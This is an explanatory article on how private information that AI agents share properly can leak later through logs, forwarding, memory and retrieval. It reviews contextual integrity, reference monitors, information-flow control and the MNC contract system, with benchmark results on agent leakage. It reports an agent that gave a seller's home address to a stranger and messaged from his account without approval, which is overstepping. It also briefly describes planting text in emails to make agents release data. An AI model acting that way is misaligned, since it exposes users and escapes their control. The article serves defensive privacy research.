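# How information shared safely once leaks later in AI agents: memory, forwarding, retrieval and the limits of policy checks

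## What does it mean for information to be safe to share once?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools. It reads a calendar, sends a message, reads the reply and decides what to do next, often with nobody watching. People use agents to book tables, sort mail and arrange meetings. This work uses private information, some of which the agent has to share with other people or programs. Sharing it may be entirely proper, because the right recipient gets it for a good reason. The information may still leak later if the recipient logs it, stores it, passes it on or brings it up somewhere else. These later leaks are a different problem from the more familiar one, where an agent immediately tells the wrong person something.

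### Agents, memory and one appointment

A language model only turns text into text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input (the prompt), runs the tools and manages whatever the agent keeps. To use a tool, for instance to open a calendar or send an email, the model outputs a request known as a tool call. The harness carries out the request and puts the result into the next prompt. Consumer products now work this way. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, an Associated Press report, describes Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots as running on the same models as chatbots, except that this loop lets them act when the user isn't looking.

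The model carries nothing over from one session to the next. To keep information between sessions, the harness needs persistent memory, a store of notes that outlast the task in which the agent wrote them. Retrieval brings stored text back into the prompt, by a search, by direct lookup or automatically. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) points out that in an agent, the model chooses when to search and what to search for, so nobody knows in advance which documents it will access. Persistent memory differs from memorisation, in which a model absorbs passages of its training data into its parameters. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) notes that a user can look into a memory feature and remove an entry, which nobody can do with parameters.

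Suppose an employee has a medical appointment on Tuesday from 10 to 11. The employee's assistant is an agent that can read the calendar entry. A second agent, the company's meeting coordinator, proposes a project meeting on Tuesday at 10. The assistant replies that 10 is not possible but 11 is. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, use a similar scheduling case and warn that a longer reply with words such as "medical" removed might still reveal the reason, because someone can sometimes guess it from the pattern of busy hours. The short reply avoids most of that risk. It is the first disclosure, meaning the first transfer of the fact from someone who legitimately holds it to a recipient, and it is a good one because it gives the coordinator only what the task requires.

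The coordinator's harness writes every message, including the reply, to a log so that engineers can find out why a booking went wrong. Anyone with access to the log can now read a name, a date and an hour when the employee was away. The coordinator also writes itself a note, "not available Tuesdays at 10", so that it won't have to ask next time. The note is less accurate than the reply because it turns one appointment into a weekly one. The employee's manager wants to know why the meeting moved, so the coordinator forwards the reply to the manager's agent. Five weeks later, a colleague who is planning a workshop asks the coordinator about good times, and a search of its memory returns the note. The colleague knows that a nearby clinic holds a certain consultation on Tuesday mornings, and guesses that the employee attends it.

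The logging, storage, forwarding and retrieval that followed the reply are all secondary uses of the information. They are ordinary, because people want software that keeps logs and remembers preferences. Retrieval can also leak the information more directly. The employee's own assistant might keep a note of the appointment, including the reason for it, and draw on that note weeks later while drafting an email to the colleague. The email would then reveal the medical fact itself, and the colleague would not have to infer it.

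### Why "safe" describes a flow

The employee would probably object to the colleague's discovery and not to the coordinator's reply, although both concern the same hour on the same Tuesday. A theory of privacy that sorts facts into secret and public has trouble explaining the difference. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposes a theory that can explain it, contextual integrity, which requires the gathering and spreading of information to fit the norms of the setting in which they take place. The paper's immediate subject was surveillance in public places, where older theories struggled to explain what was wrong with recording things that anyone could see. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) separates norms of appropriateness, which concern what information suits a setting, from norms of distribution, which govern where the information may go from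 there. The theory therefore covered onward sharing from the beginning.

Nissenbaum's later restatement of contextual integrity, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), describes each flow of information by five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, for example with consent, in confidence or because a law requires it. On this account, privacy is appropriate flow and does not require secrecy, so a patient who tells a doctor about symptoms has not given up any privacy. Nobody can judge a flow without specifying all five parameters.

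In the assistant's reply, the subject is the employee, the sender is the assistant, the recipient is the coordinator, the information is whether an hour is free, and the principle is that it serves to arrange this meeting. When the colleague's question brings the note back, the subject and type of information stay the same, but the coordinator is now the sender, the colleague is the recipient, and the condition about this one meeting has been lost. The first flow was proper and the second is at least doubtful, but inspecting the words "not available at 10" would not reveal the difference. "Safe to share" therefore describes a flow, and calling a fact safe to share is incomplete without saying who is sharing it with whom and on what conditions. *Say Something Else* (2026) gives an everyday example: a detail may be appropriate to share with a close friend, risky to share with a manager and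 unnecessary in a dealing about housing.

KC and colleagues apply the theory to assistants with memory. In their example, a user shares medical information to get health advice, and the system later uses it in an email to a colleague. The user gave the information freely and may even have turned on the memory feature, but moving the information from one setting to another is still a violation. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), on disabled people's use of conversational assistants, calls this a temporal version of the problem, in which the setting changes because time passes, without any new decision to share.

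KC and colleagues also explain why inspection tends to miss such cases. They call a harm compositional when each step is lawful on its own, the harm would not have occurred without every step, and the whole chain breaks the norms of the original setting. For example, a person confides something to a friend, the friend mentions it at a dinner, and a guest repeats it to the person's employer. A reviewer who checks the steps one at a time will correctly find nothing wrong with any of them. The argument relies on constructed examples, so it shows that such chains are possible but not how common they are.

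Nissenbaum presumes that a new flow of information is wrong if it breaches an established norm, but she allows exceptions after weighing the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Doctors who pass patient data to public health officials during an outbreak, for example, may be serving the purposes of medicine even if a patient would rather they didn't. A rule against all secondary use would therefore be too broad.

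Agents raise two difficulties for the theory. The first is that its five parameters describe transfers from one party to another, and some secondary use involves no transfer. If the coordinator used its own notes to rank employees by how often they turn down meetings, it would not be transferring the information to anyone. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth parameter for use, which American privacy rules for health and finance often mention, and in 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded" that it might be necessary. The second difficulty is knowing which norms apply. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the relevant norms are hard to identify beforehand because an agent may work in many settings at once and turn a single instruction into actions across several services. Some researchers would discard the theory for agents altogether.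 The appointment example does not require that, since most people can say what an office colleague should and should not learn about a doctor's visit, but someone has to write the answer down in a form that software can apply.

### Writing the limits down

The scope of a disclosure is the set of limits attached to it. Xu and colleagues divide the scope into six parts and write them as a formal contract that a program can check. One part concerns sinks, which are any places data can flow to, such as another agent, a tool, a log or a memory store. For the assistant's reply, the scope might look like this.

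| Part of the scope | For the assistant's reply | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Arranging this one meeting | Ranking employees by availability |
| Recipient | The meeting coordinator | Posting the reply in a team thread |
| Fields | Whether a proposed time is possible, and the time chosen | The reason, or the rest of the calendar |
| Lifetime | A single exchange | Bringing it up five weeks later |
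| Permitted sinks | None beyond the coordinator | The log and the manager's agent |
| Storage in memory | Not allowed | The note about Tuesdays |

The final meeting time is the result of the task and goes into everyone's invitation. The scope applies to the reply that led to it. The drawback of this limit is that a coordinator that isn't allowed to keep the reply will have to ask again next time.

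The assistant could of course add a sentence to its message asking the coordinator not to pass it on. That leaves everything to the recipient, which may overlook the sentence or drop it when it summarises. Enforcement needs a component that does not depend on the model's cooperation, and computer security has had a name for such a component since 1972. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to share one machine and worried that one of them might write a program to get round its controls. His report describes a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. Anderson set three requirements:

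- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system invokes it for every access, without exception.
- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

A monitor that an attacker can alter is worthless, and one that some programs can skip offers no protection against those programs. If the monitor is too large to examine, nobody can know that it meets the other two requirements. Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the machine suspended that check whenever the operating system was working on the user's behalf, and the operating system had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely. The requirements appear almost word for word in a current US government control, which CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces. For agents, the requirement to check every access is the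 hardest to meet, because it depends on where in the harness the monitor sits.

A reference monitor enforces its policy. Irvine's *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education* notes that it does not check whether that policy is appropriate. If the company's policy lets every colleague search the coordinator's memory, even a flawless monitor will allow any of them to retrieve the note about Tuesdays.

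A list of who may open which file also doesn't determine what happens to copies. The coordinator's note is a new object, and nothing about it shows that it came from a calendar entry with a medical reason. Labels connect a copy to the restrictions on its source. A label is a machine-readable tag that travels with data and records who may receive it or how far the system should trust it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the idea to work by Dorothy Denning in 1976. In the simplest scheme, data is labeled either public or secret. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) also describes a more detailed one, in which the label is a set of permitted users.

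Information-flow control enforces labels by attaching them to incoming data, passing them on to everything derived from that data, and checking them before anything leaves. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies this method to a command-line shell for agents, gives the confidentiality rule that data may go out only if all of its recipients may read it. If the people in set A may read one item and the people in set B may read another, a summary of both may go only to people who are in both sets (A ∩ B). A message containing that summary may go to a group S only if everyone in S belongs to both sets (S ⊆ A ∩ B).

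Applied strictly, this rule would prevent the meeting. The calendar entry's label permits two readers, the employee and the assistant. The reply "not 10, but 11" derives from the entry and inherits its label, so the assistant cannot send it to the coordinator. Somebody has to decide to release this small derived fact but not its source. This is called declassification, the deliberate release of something derived from protected data, and it gives the reply a new label that adds the coordinator. If the coordinator then writes its note, the note inherits the new label. The colleague is not on that label, so the check blocks the retrieval five weeks later.

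The example also shows a limit of plain reader sets, which record who may see the reply but not the purpose or the expiry date. Declassification is also an obvious target for an attacker, who might plant text in an email to persuade an agent to release data. This is one reason labels also record whether data is trusted. The system can then refuse to send data to an unauthorised reader unless it can verify that no untrusted text influenced the decision.

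### When the first step is the wrong one

Much of the public worry about agents concerns a simpler failure. In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, Grantham-Philips reports, a stranger was outside Robb's house late at night to buy the keyboard. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had agreed to a sale, given the man Robb's home address and sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account when he arrived. Robb had expected the agent to ask him first. He traced the disclosure to "always allow" permissions he had granted for his Marketplace profile, where he had entered a pickup address.

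Sellers routinely give buyers their addresses, so the recipient and the type of information were ordinary. But the seller had not approved the disclosure, and that approval is what Nissenbaum would call a transmission principle. The first disclosure was therefore the mistake, and a request for confirmation before the message was sent would have given Robb the chance to stop it.

Other first-step failures have the same remedy in principle. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), a system that examines an agent's planned messages before it sends them, distinguishes three such failures. The agent can share the protected fact or too much detail, use a channel with too wide an audience, such as a calendar description or a group thread, or omit the fact but include enough context for the recipient to deduce it. The employee's assistant could have made any of these mistakes in its reply to the coordinator. Mireshghallah,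 in *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, recalls an OpenAI livestream in which ChatGPT wrote an email to everyone in a Secret Santa gift exchange. The email listed each person's gift and told the recipients to keep it a surprise.

Robb's case is alarming, but a check on one message could have caught it. In the same Associated Press report, Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, says that an agent that reads its owner's inbox also reads what friends and family sent there, whether or not they agreed to that. A check on those messages when they were sent would have found no problem, because they went to the right person.

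## If two agents send the same message, why does it matter what may happen to it next?

Suppose two assistants answer the meeting coordinator with the same words, "not 10, but 11". One sends only the text. The other attaches the scope, in a form that the coordinator's harness checks before doing anything else with the message. On the day, the two replies would look equally private. Five weeks later, the bare text may be in a log, the manager's inbox and the coordinator's memory, while the text with the scope should have reached none of them.

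Minimum-Necessary Communication (MNC), the system Xu and colleagues built, attaches the scope. It also helps choose the message by picking the one that reveals the least while still getting the task done. These protections are separate, and a system can be good at one but very poor at the other.

### The contract and the checks

In MNC's notation, the six-part scope is a contract:

c = (p, r, F, ℓ, φ, μ)

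The letters stand for purpose, recipient, fields, lifetime, permitted sinks and storage. For storage, μ is 1 if an agent may write the information to memory and 0 if not. The application that runs the agents, or whoever sets its policy, issues the contract without input from the receiving agent.

For the assistant's reply, p is schedule_meeting, F contains slot_feasible and selected_slot, φ is empty and μ is 0. Xu and colleagues use almost the same contract in their scheduling example.

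Whenever an agent does something that matters for privacy, the runtime describes it as an event, e = (s, r, p, ch, d, t), which records the sender, recipient, purpose, channel, disclosed object and time. The monitor compares the event with the contract, and what it compares depends on the operation:

- **Release:** the recipient, purpose, fields, channel and expiry time must all fit the contract.
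- **Forwarding:** the next sink must be in φ.
- **Writing to memory:** μ must be 1.
- **Reading from memory:** the monitor checks the recipient, purpose and lifetime again.

The reply to the coordinator passes the release check. The empty φ then blocks the log entry and the copy for the manager's agent, and μ = 0 blocks the note about Tuesdays.

Checking again at reading time matters when an application allows some storage, as many will want to. Suppose the contract had allowed storage by setting μ to 1, with a lifetime of a week, so that the coordinator could reschedule without asking again. The colleague's question about a workshop comes four weeks after that deadline, so the monitor refuses the read. The purpose check would be less dependable, because it relies on labels and someone has to decide how narrow to make them. A workshop is a kind of meeting, so a search with schedule_meeting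 as its declared purpose would match the contract, and only the deadline would stop it.

Because the note is a new object, MNC also needs an inheritance rule. A derived object may keep or tighten the scope of its source but may not widen it. With primes marking the derived object, the rule is:

F' ⊆ F, φ' ⊆ φ, ℓ' ≤ ℓ, μ' ≤ μ

A paraphrase of the reply is therefore still bound by the reply's contract. This works only if ℓ is a fixed deadline. If ℓ were a duration that restarted with each copy, the coordinator could keep the fact forever by rewriting its note once a week.

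The formula leaves out the purpose p and the recipient r. Omitting the recipient is understandable, because forwarding changes the recipient and φ already limits who that can be. Omitting the purpose is harder to justify, because none of the four conditions stops a derived note from acquiring a new purpose, such as ranking employees by availability. Xu and colleagues do say in the text that a derived object cannot broaden its source's scope, and they assume that a trusted authority issues the contracts, which presumably covers the gap. An implementer would still do better to add the purpose to the formula.

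### Choosing what to say

The contract limits what a message may contain, but something still has to produce the message. In MNC the application supplies a finite list of candidates. For the appointment, these might be the full reason, a summary of the morning with the word "medical" taken out, a bare "10 is not possible", and "not 10, but 11". A validator throws out every candidate that breaks the contract or leaves the recipient unable to do its job. The full reason goes because F has no field for it, and the summary goes because it gives the other busy hours. "10 is not possible" complies with the contract but leaves the coordinator without a time. From whatever remains, MNC picks the candidate with the lowest estimated risk:

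d* = arg min R(d; H, Z) over d in D, subject to valid(d) = 1 and need(d, p, r) = 1

D is the list of candidates, Z is the public context and H is the history of earlier disclosures. The risk estimate R can be cautious rules, a ranking of message types or a trained model. The core version, MNC-C, evaluates each disclosure under its current contract and does not use H, while an extended version also keeps a cumulative budget. If no candidate qualifies, the system can hand the private computation to a trusted broker, ask the user or send nothing.

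Here, "minimum necessary" means only the least risky sufficient message on the list. If the developer didn't think to list "not 10, but 11", MNC won't find it.

Xu and colleagues tested whether deleting sensitive words is enough to protect a private fact, using cases from procurement, healthcare referrals and staffing in which related facts together point to the private one. They measured how much more accurately an attacker could guess the private fact from the agents' internal messages than from the public result alone. When the agents shared everything, three attacking models gained 32.7, 67.3 and 54.2 percentage points. Redaction reduced the gain but did not eliminate it. MNC's message was a receipt, a short fixed-form statement of the result that leaves out how it came about. It reduced the gain to zero for all three models, as one would expect from a message that only repeats what everyone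 will learn anyway.

### Combining two contracts

MNC's inheritance rule covers an object with one source, but agents usually work from several. The coordinator collects replies from everyone invited and writes "both can do 11". This sentence derives from two replies, so it has to satisfy the conditions of both contracts:

- φ' ⊆ φ₁ and φ' ⊆ φ₂, so φ' ⊆ φ₁ ∩ φ₂
- ℓ' ≤ ℓ₁ and ℓ' ≤ ℓ₂, so ℓ' ≤ min(ℓ₁, ℓ₂)

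The fields intersect in the same way, and an agent may store the result only if both contracts permit storage. With slightly looser contracts than the one above, the result might look like this.

| | Employee's reply | Second attendee's reply | "Both can do 11" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted sinks | Calendar service, room-booking tool | Calendar service, manager's agent | Calendar service |
| Lifetime | Until Tuesday evening | Until Friday | Until Tuesday evening |
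| Storage in memory | No | Yes | No |

The manager's agent can't receive the combined sentence because the employee's contract doesn't include that agent, and the manager would learn something about the employee from it. Nothing stricter is needed, since the calendar service is on both lists and blocking it would protect nobody. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) sets the same standard for ordinary programs, giving a value computed from two others the least restrictive label that keeps all the restrictions on both. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) adopts this standard for company agents, whose policies also cover budgets and human approvals.

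Purpose and recipient are harder to combine, because an MNC contract has a single value for each. If two sources have different purposes, no purpose satisfies both, so strictly nobody may use the combined object. Pardo and Le Métayer (2019), in *Analysis of Privacy Policies to Enhance Informed Consent (Extended Version)*, relax this by arranging purposes in a hierarchy. A newsletter is a kind of advertising, so a policy that allows newsletters and one that allows advertising can combine into one that allows newsletters. Their rule also takes the earlier deletion date, and they offer a proof that the combined policy is at least as strict as each of its sources. For recipients, though, the proof only works if one belongs to the other, as Google belongs to Alphabet. Given two unrelated companies, their formula returns the second, which the first policy never allowed, when the safe result would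 be no recipient.

Permitted fields can run out in the same way. If one contract permits only a time and another permits only a wheelchair user's room requirement, F₁ ∩ F₂ is empty and the coordinator can write nothing. The remedy is to treat the parts of the combined message separately. Fides, the Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, can give each field of a tool's result its own label. The time and the room requirement could then each keep their own limits, and the intersection would apply only to a statement that combines them.

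Merging contracts also loses track of who imposed which limit. Myers and Liskov avoid this by keeping a separate list of readers for each owner of the data. In their example, owner o1 allows readers r1 and r2, and owner o2 allows r2 and r3, so only r2 may read the result. If o2 later adds r1 to its own list, r1 gets access without anyone overriding o1. A merged list containing only r2 would not show whose consent was missing. In the meeting example, the employee may later be happy for the manager to know, and the system then needs a record that the employee's contract was the only obstacle. MNC's derived objects keep a record of their origins, so a developer could use it to track who imposed each limit.

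These ideas are not new. *A Policy Profile for Croissant* (2026) points to XACML, an access-control standard from the early 2000s, whose deny-overrides option lets one refusal outweigh any permission. Similar rules now appear in designs for agents. *ClawMMU* (2026) describes a memory system in which an agent may use derived memory only where it could use every input. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, applies the principle to authority instead of data. When one agent delegates to another, only the permissions they share apply, along with all the prohibitions on either agent. According to *A Policy Profile for Croissant*, older systems such as Amazon's Clean Rooms keep the policy in one provider's control software, whereas an MNC contract travels with the message, at least as far as the monitor reaches. Limits that can only tighten cause their own problems in long tasks.

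### The same words under different enforcement

To find out what the contract adds, Xu and colleagues held the text of the receipt fixed and changed only the mechanism around it. They tested one legitimate operation, delivery from a worker agent to the coordinator, and four forbidden ones: forwarding, external logging, lasting storage and retrieval after expiry. A policy that rewrote the message safely but had no control over it afterward let through 99.9% of the forbidden uses. MNC-C let through 0.4% and still delivered 99.6% of the legitimate messages.

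Xu and colleagues' larger experiment used an adapted version of *MAGPIE*, a benchmark by Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025) consisting of 200 negotiations between agents with private facts that bear on the deal. A typical fact might be that an investor will withdraw in 24 months. Juneja and colleagues explicitly told the agents which facts to keep to themselves, but agents running on GPT-5 still leaked 25.0% of the private information and agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked 50.7%, mostly through hints. Both models are now well behind the best, but the result explains why Xu and colleagues did not want to rely on instructing agents to keep information private.

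Xu and colleagues ran the 200 scenarios on each of three small open models, for 600 runs per policy. The agents kept planning, calling tools and reading their memory after each intervention, so a withheld fact could affect everything that followed. Five attackers, ranging from a simple word-frequency classifier to one built with knowledge of how the policy worked, then tried to infer the protected information from the internal record. The score is how much better the most successful attacker did with that record than with the public result alone.

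| | Nothing limits later use | A monitor limits later use |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents share freely** | Raw sharing: attacker gains 32.6 points; 97.6% of forbidden uses succeed | Monitor alone: attacker gains 24.6 points; 0.8% of forbidden uses succeed |
| **Agents send a minimal message** | Rewriting alone: attacker gains 6.3 points; 99.9% of forbidden uses succeed | MNC-C: attacker gains 3.5 points; 0.4% of forbidden uses succeed |

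In each cell, the attacker's gain comes from the negotiations, while the share of forbidden uses comes from the separate test with identical text.

Choosing the message provides most of the protection against the attacker, while the monitor provides nearly all of the protection against reuse. A monitor alone is weak against the attacker because it lets an authorised recipient receive the whole story, including the reason. It still helps somewhat, probably because it keeps some material out of the logs and memory that the attacker reads.

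The form of the message is enough to explain the last drop in the attacker's gain, from 6.3 points to 3.5, so the monitor may not have contributed to it. Xu and colleagues included another policy that always sends a fixed-form receipt but has no control over what happens next, and the attacker's gain under it was also 3.5 points. That policy matched MNC-C exactly on what the attacker could infer, but it let through 95.4% of the forbidden later uses, which is almost as bad as having no protection at all.

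The task results are stranger, because agents using MNC-C negotiated better despite knowing less. They succeeded in 56.7% of runs, against 37.3% for raw sharing and 32.5% for rewriting alone. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, describes MAGPIE's scenarios as solvable once everyone reveals their private facts, so withholding those facts should block agreement. The adapted runs seem to involve an easier task. Xu and colleagues wrote a separate set of cases to remove the assumption that every task has a safe receipt, which suggests that the main runs rely on it. Small models may also cope better with short structured messages, and MNC-C's runs used about 23% less text than raw sharing. Either way, the success rates are poor evidence about tasks where the other side needs the private fact itself.

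*PiSAs* also objects that MAGPIE puts a penalty on each private item without specifying who may receive it. A negotiation can therefore show that a fact was disclosed, but we can't tell from MAGPIE's labels whether it reached the wrong agent. Evidence on that point has to come from the test with identical text.

### How much the result depends on the set-up

The 99.9% figure follows almost entirely from the design of the rewriting software. The software only edits messages and has no component that could refuse a log entry, so when the experimenters attempt a forbidden one, it goes through. The figure is the share of attempted violations that succeed, and it doesn't measure how often agents would attempt one in ordinary work.

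In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 scenarios with no attacker, arranging the agents in different ways. Larger arrangements bring in agents that were not party to the original exchange, and disclosure to these added agents reached 52.2%. That figure is not a general rate, because the choice of software framework alone changed leakage by a factor of 150. But the finding is enough to show that the forbidden uses in MNC's test are realistic.

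The plain monitor already reached 0.8%, and Xu and colleagues do not report how many cases lie behind these rates, so the gap between 0.8% and MNC-C's 0.4% could be noise. In effect, the reuse result supports monitors in general, and MNC adds the combination of a monitor with a well-chosen message. Xu and colleagues caution that their simplified stand-ins for other systems do not show MNC to be better than Fides. It is also a little odd that MNC-C misses anything, because comparing a recipient with a list should give the right answer every time. The remaining 0.4% presumably comes from the software around the comparison, for instance from an event recorded with the wrong purpose.

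The three models are small, at 7 to 8 billion parameters, and were old by 2026. This hardly matters for the reuse test, since the monitor's comparison does not involve a model, but it could matter a good deal for the negotiations, because a stronger model might avoid disclosing the reason without any help. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for that, since a leading model given the whole conversation leaked in only 1 of 48 outputs. But when the same model was asked to summarise conversations for another agent in 25 words, its summaries scored 0.98 for preserving the facts and 0.53 for preserving the rules about using them, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that receives such a summary can't follow a rule that was left out, however capable it is. This is a good reason to keep the scope separate from the prose.

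The application's developer then has to write the scope, because MNC needs them to supply a contract, a list of candidate messages, a validator and a risk estimate. That seems manageable for a scheduling tool, which handles the same few requests all day, but it is much harder for a general assistant, whose developer can't foresee what users will ask. The agents are unlikely to add the missing restrictions themselves. When Wang and colleagues reviewed 40 summaries of conversations that contained no privacy rule, only 3 added any restriction on the protected fact.

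Mistakes in the scope also cause leaks. Wang and colleagues attached a machine-readable list of permitted audiences to each fact, and with correct lists neither of their two main models leaked in 48 outputs each. With 5% of the audience labels wrong, the models leaked 2 and 3 times, and with 30% wrong, 11 and 15 times. With the lists inverted, they leaked in 44 and 38 of the 48 outputs, about as often as with no list. MNC's monitor would fail just as badly if a contract named the wrong recipient.

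Software may even be better than the model at wording the message. Xu and colleagues ran MNC-C on 50 live scenarios from AgentLeak, a benchmark for leaks between agents. When the model wrote the authorised message, an automatic matcher found no leaks, but only 64% of the tasks succeeded, because the model broke the required format or copied values wrongly. When ordinary code assembled the message from the authorised fields, all the tasks succeeded. This is a good result for privacy, but it gives the developer even more of the work.

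Xu and colleagues guarantee that no later operation can widen a disclosure's scope, provided that the contract's issuer is trustworthy and the monitor mediates every channel in question. The second condition fails if, for example, the coordinator belongs to another company and its harness has no such monitor. The contract then arrives as a few extra fields that no program reads.

Data protection researchers addressed this problem long before AI agents with sticky policies, which are machine-readable rules that stay attached to data as it moves between organisations. *Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points* (2026) notes that a sticky policy does not itself decide whether to grant a request, so another component has to. *Privacy by design in big data* (2015) called the enforcement of these policies weak in principle, because the person concerned has to trust everyone who handles the data.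 It suggested building the person's preferences into an encryption key, so that only the right recipients could open the data. Such encryption might keep the reply from the manager's agent, but it can't control what the coordinator does with it, because the coordinator has to read the reply to book the meeting.

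## How does an assistant's memory bring up facts in the wrong setting?

A fact can reach the wrong setting even if no other company or agent ever handles it. An employee might ask their assistant what to discuss with the doctor on Tuesday, and weeks later the assistant might mention the clinic in an email to a colleague about moving a workshop. This can happen because the assistant uses the same memory for all of the employee's tasks, and each task has a different reader.

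### Writing a memory

The simplest kind of memory is a list of short notes that the model writes during a conversation, as in ChatGPT's first memory feature, which OpenAI launched in April 2024. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model calls an internal tool, "bio," to add, change or delete an entry when something seems useful for later. One of the paper's examples is a note that a user fears failure, particularly in major career decisions.

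A newer method builds the memory in the background. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a process that combines many past conversations into an up-to-date picture of the user. It also updates entries as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026." This stops the assistant from recommending restaurants in the wrong country. But the update keeps the fact, so the employee's appointment would stay in memory as a past event.

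An assistant can also keep the raw conversations and consult them later. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. Raw history preserves the setting in which the user said something, which a one-line note usually loses, but it also preserves everything else the user said that day, including the reason for the appointment. Both methods can store the same fact, and OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it.

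### How the memory comes back

Some assistants fetch stored text with a search tool, which the model has to call. Others rely on automatic insertion, in which the harness pastes the memory into the prompt before the model has done anything. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write the simplest version as

p = [M ‖ q]

where M is the user's entire set of memories, q is the new request, and the bars mean that the harness joins the two texts together.

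Automatic insertion involves no tool call. The appointment is already in the prompt when the model starts on the email to the colleague, and a check that runs only on tool calls would not have run by then. Sending the email is a tool call, so the check could examine the email at that point, but the appointment would then be a phrase in ordinary prose with nothing to show that it came from a conversation about health. A system like MNC, which requires a check whenever an agent reads from memory, would therefore need that check in the code that assembles the prompt.

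Pulipaka and colleagues report that hidden instructions people have extracted from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suggest these assistants usually add a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. OpenAI's advice to use saved memories for anything people want ChatGPT to "always keep in mind" is consistent with this but doesn't describe the mechanism. The extracted instructions predate OpenAI's rebuilt memory of June 2026, which may work differently.

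Earlier research systems mostly used search to select stored memories. Once models could handle very long prompts, it became easier to include every memory and let the model work out which were relevant. The prompt then contains the user's private information even during tasks that don't need it. That information can leak through channels other than messages. In July 2026, a researcher showed that stored memories could leak through an assistant's web access.

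### What assistants choose to remember

Users may not know what is in ChatGPT's memory, because it appears to save most entries without being asked. OpenAI describes saved memories as details users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had obtained their ChatGPT records and donated them to research. For each entry, they searched the user's preceding message for expressions such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". They found a request in 84 cases, or 4%, and detected none in the rest.

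A keyword search will miss some requests, but the figure seems sound. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) repeated the analysis with 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched in several languages, allowed for misspellings, and classed 95.36% of the entries as automatic. OpenAI does tell users elsewhere in its documentation, as quoted by Dash and colleagues, that ChatGPT may save useful details "without you needing to ask". Both audits cover the older saved notes. A user's explicit request should matter even less with background synthesis.

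OpenAI says ChatGPT should not save sensitive information, such as health details, on its own initiative, but Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories of 35% of their participants. Of all memory entries, 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7% contained data in categories the law specially protects, such as health and religion. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o assigned the labels, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on average.

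Zaman and Hoque report a higher figure, with health disclosures in 41% of entries, but most of those disclosures were details such as age or occupation. The model that classified the disclosures rated 82% of all entries as posing no privacy risk and 3.6% as posing high or extreme risks.

The notes are mostly accurate. Dash and colleagues judged 84% of them to be directly grounded in what the user had said. But they tend to leave out the time and the occasion. In an example from Zaman and Hoque, a user asked about a current illness, and the resulting note said that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". The coordinator's note about Tuesdays had the same fault. Notes can also leave out the limits on a fact, as Wang and colleagues' short summaries often did.

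### When the assistant writes to someone else

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, tested whether a model with many personal facts in its memory can leave out those that don't belong in a message. They used invented people because real people's medical, legal and financial histories would be hard to get. Software generated each person's name, age and address. A model then added three life events, such as a divorce or a promotion, and related facts from nine areas of life, including health, money, housing and relationships. The 10 finished profiles averaged 147 facts each.

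The researchers paired each profile with about 45 tasks. Each task had a purpose and a recipient, such as applying for a loan by writing to a loan officer or negotiating a lease with a landlord. The same fact could be necessary in one task and inappropriate in another, so no model could do well by treating some facts as always secret.

GPT-5 then decided which facts suited which tasks, because with up to 189 facts and 49 possible tasks per profile, this was too much work for people. It judged every pair ten times from each of three attitudes to privacy known from surveys (the fundamentalist, the pragmatist and the unconcerned). The researchers kept a label only if all the judgments agreed. This left an average of 7 facts to share and 84 to withhold in each task. The remaining facts, more than 50 per task, were ambiguous and did not count.

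Each model received the whole memory at the top of its prompt, in the format ChatGPT used in September 2025, and wrote five messages for every task. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then checked which facts appeared. The main score is

Violation@n = average over facts a of [ max R(y, a) ]

R(y, a) is 1 if message y reveals fact a and 0 if it doesn't. The maximum covers every message the model wrote in tasks where a should have stayed private, with n messages per task. A fact therefore counts as violated if the model reveals it even once to someone who shouldn't have it. The companion score, completeness, is the average share of necessary facts that the model included.

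| Model | Facts revealed inappropriately at least once, over five runs | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
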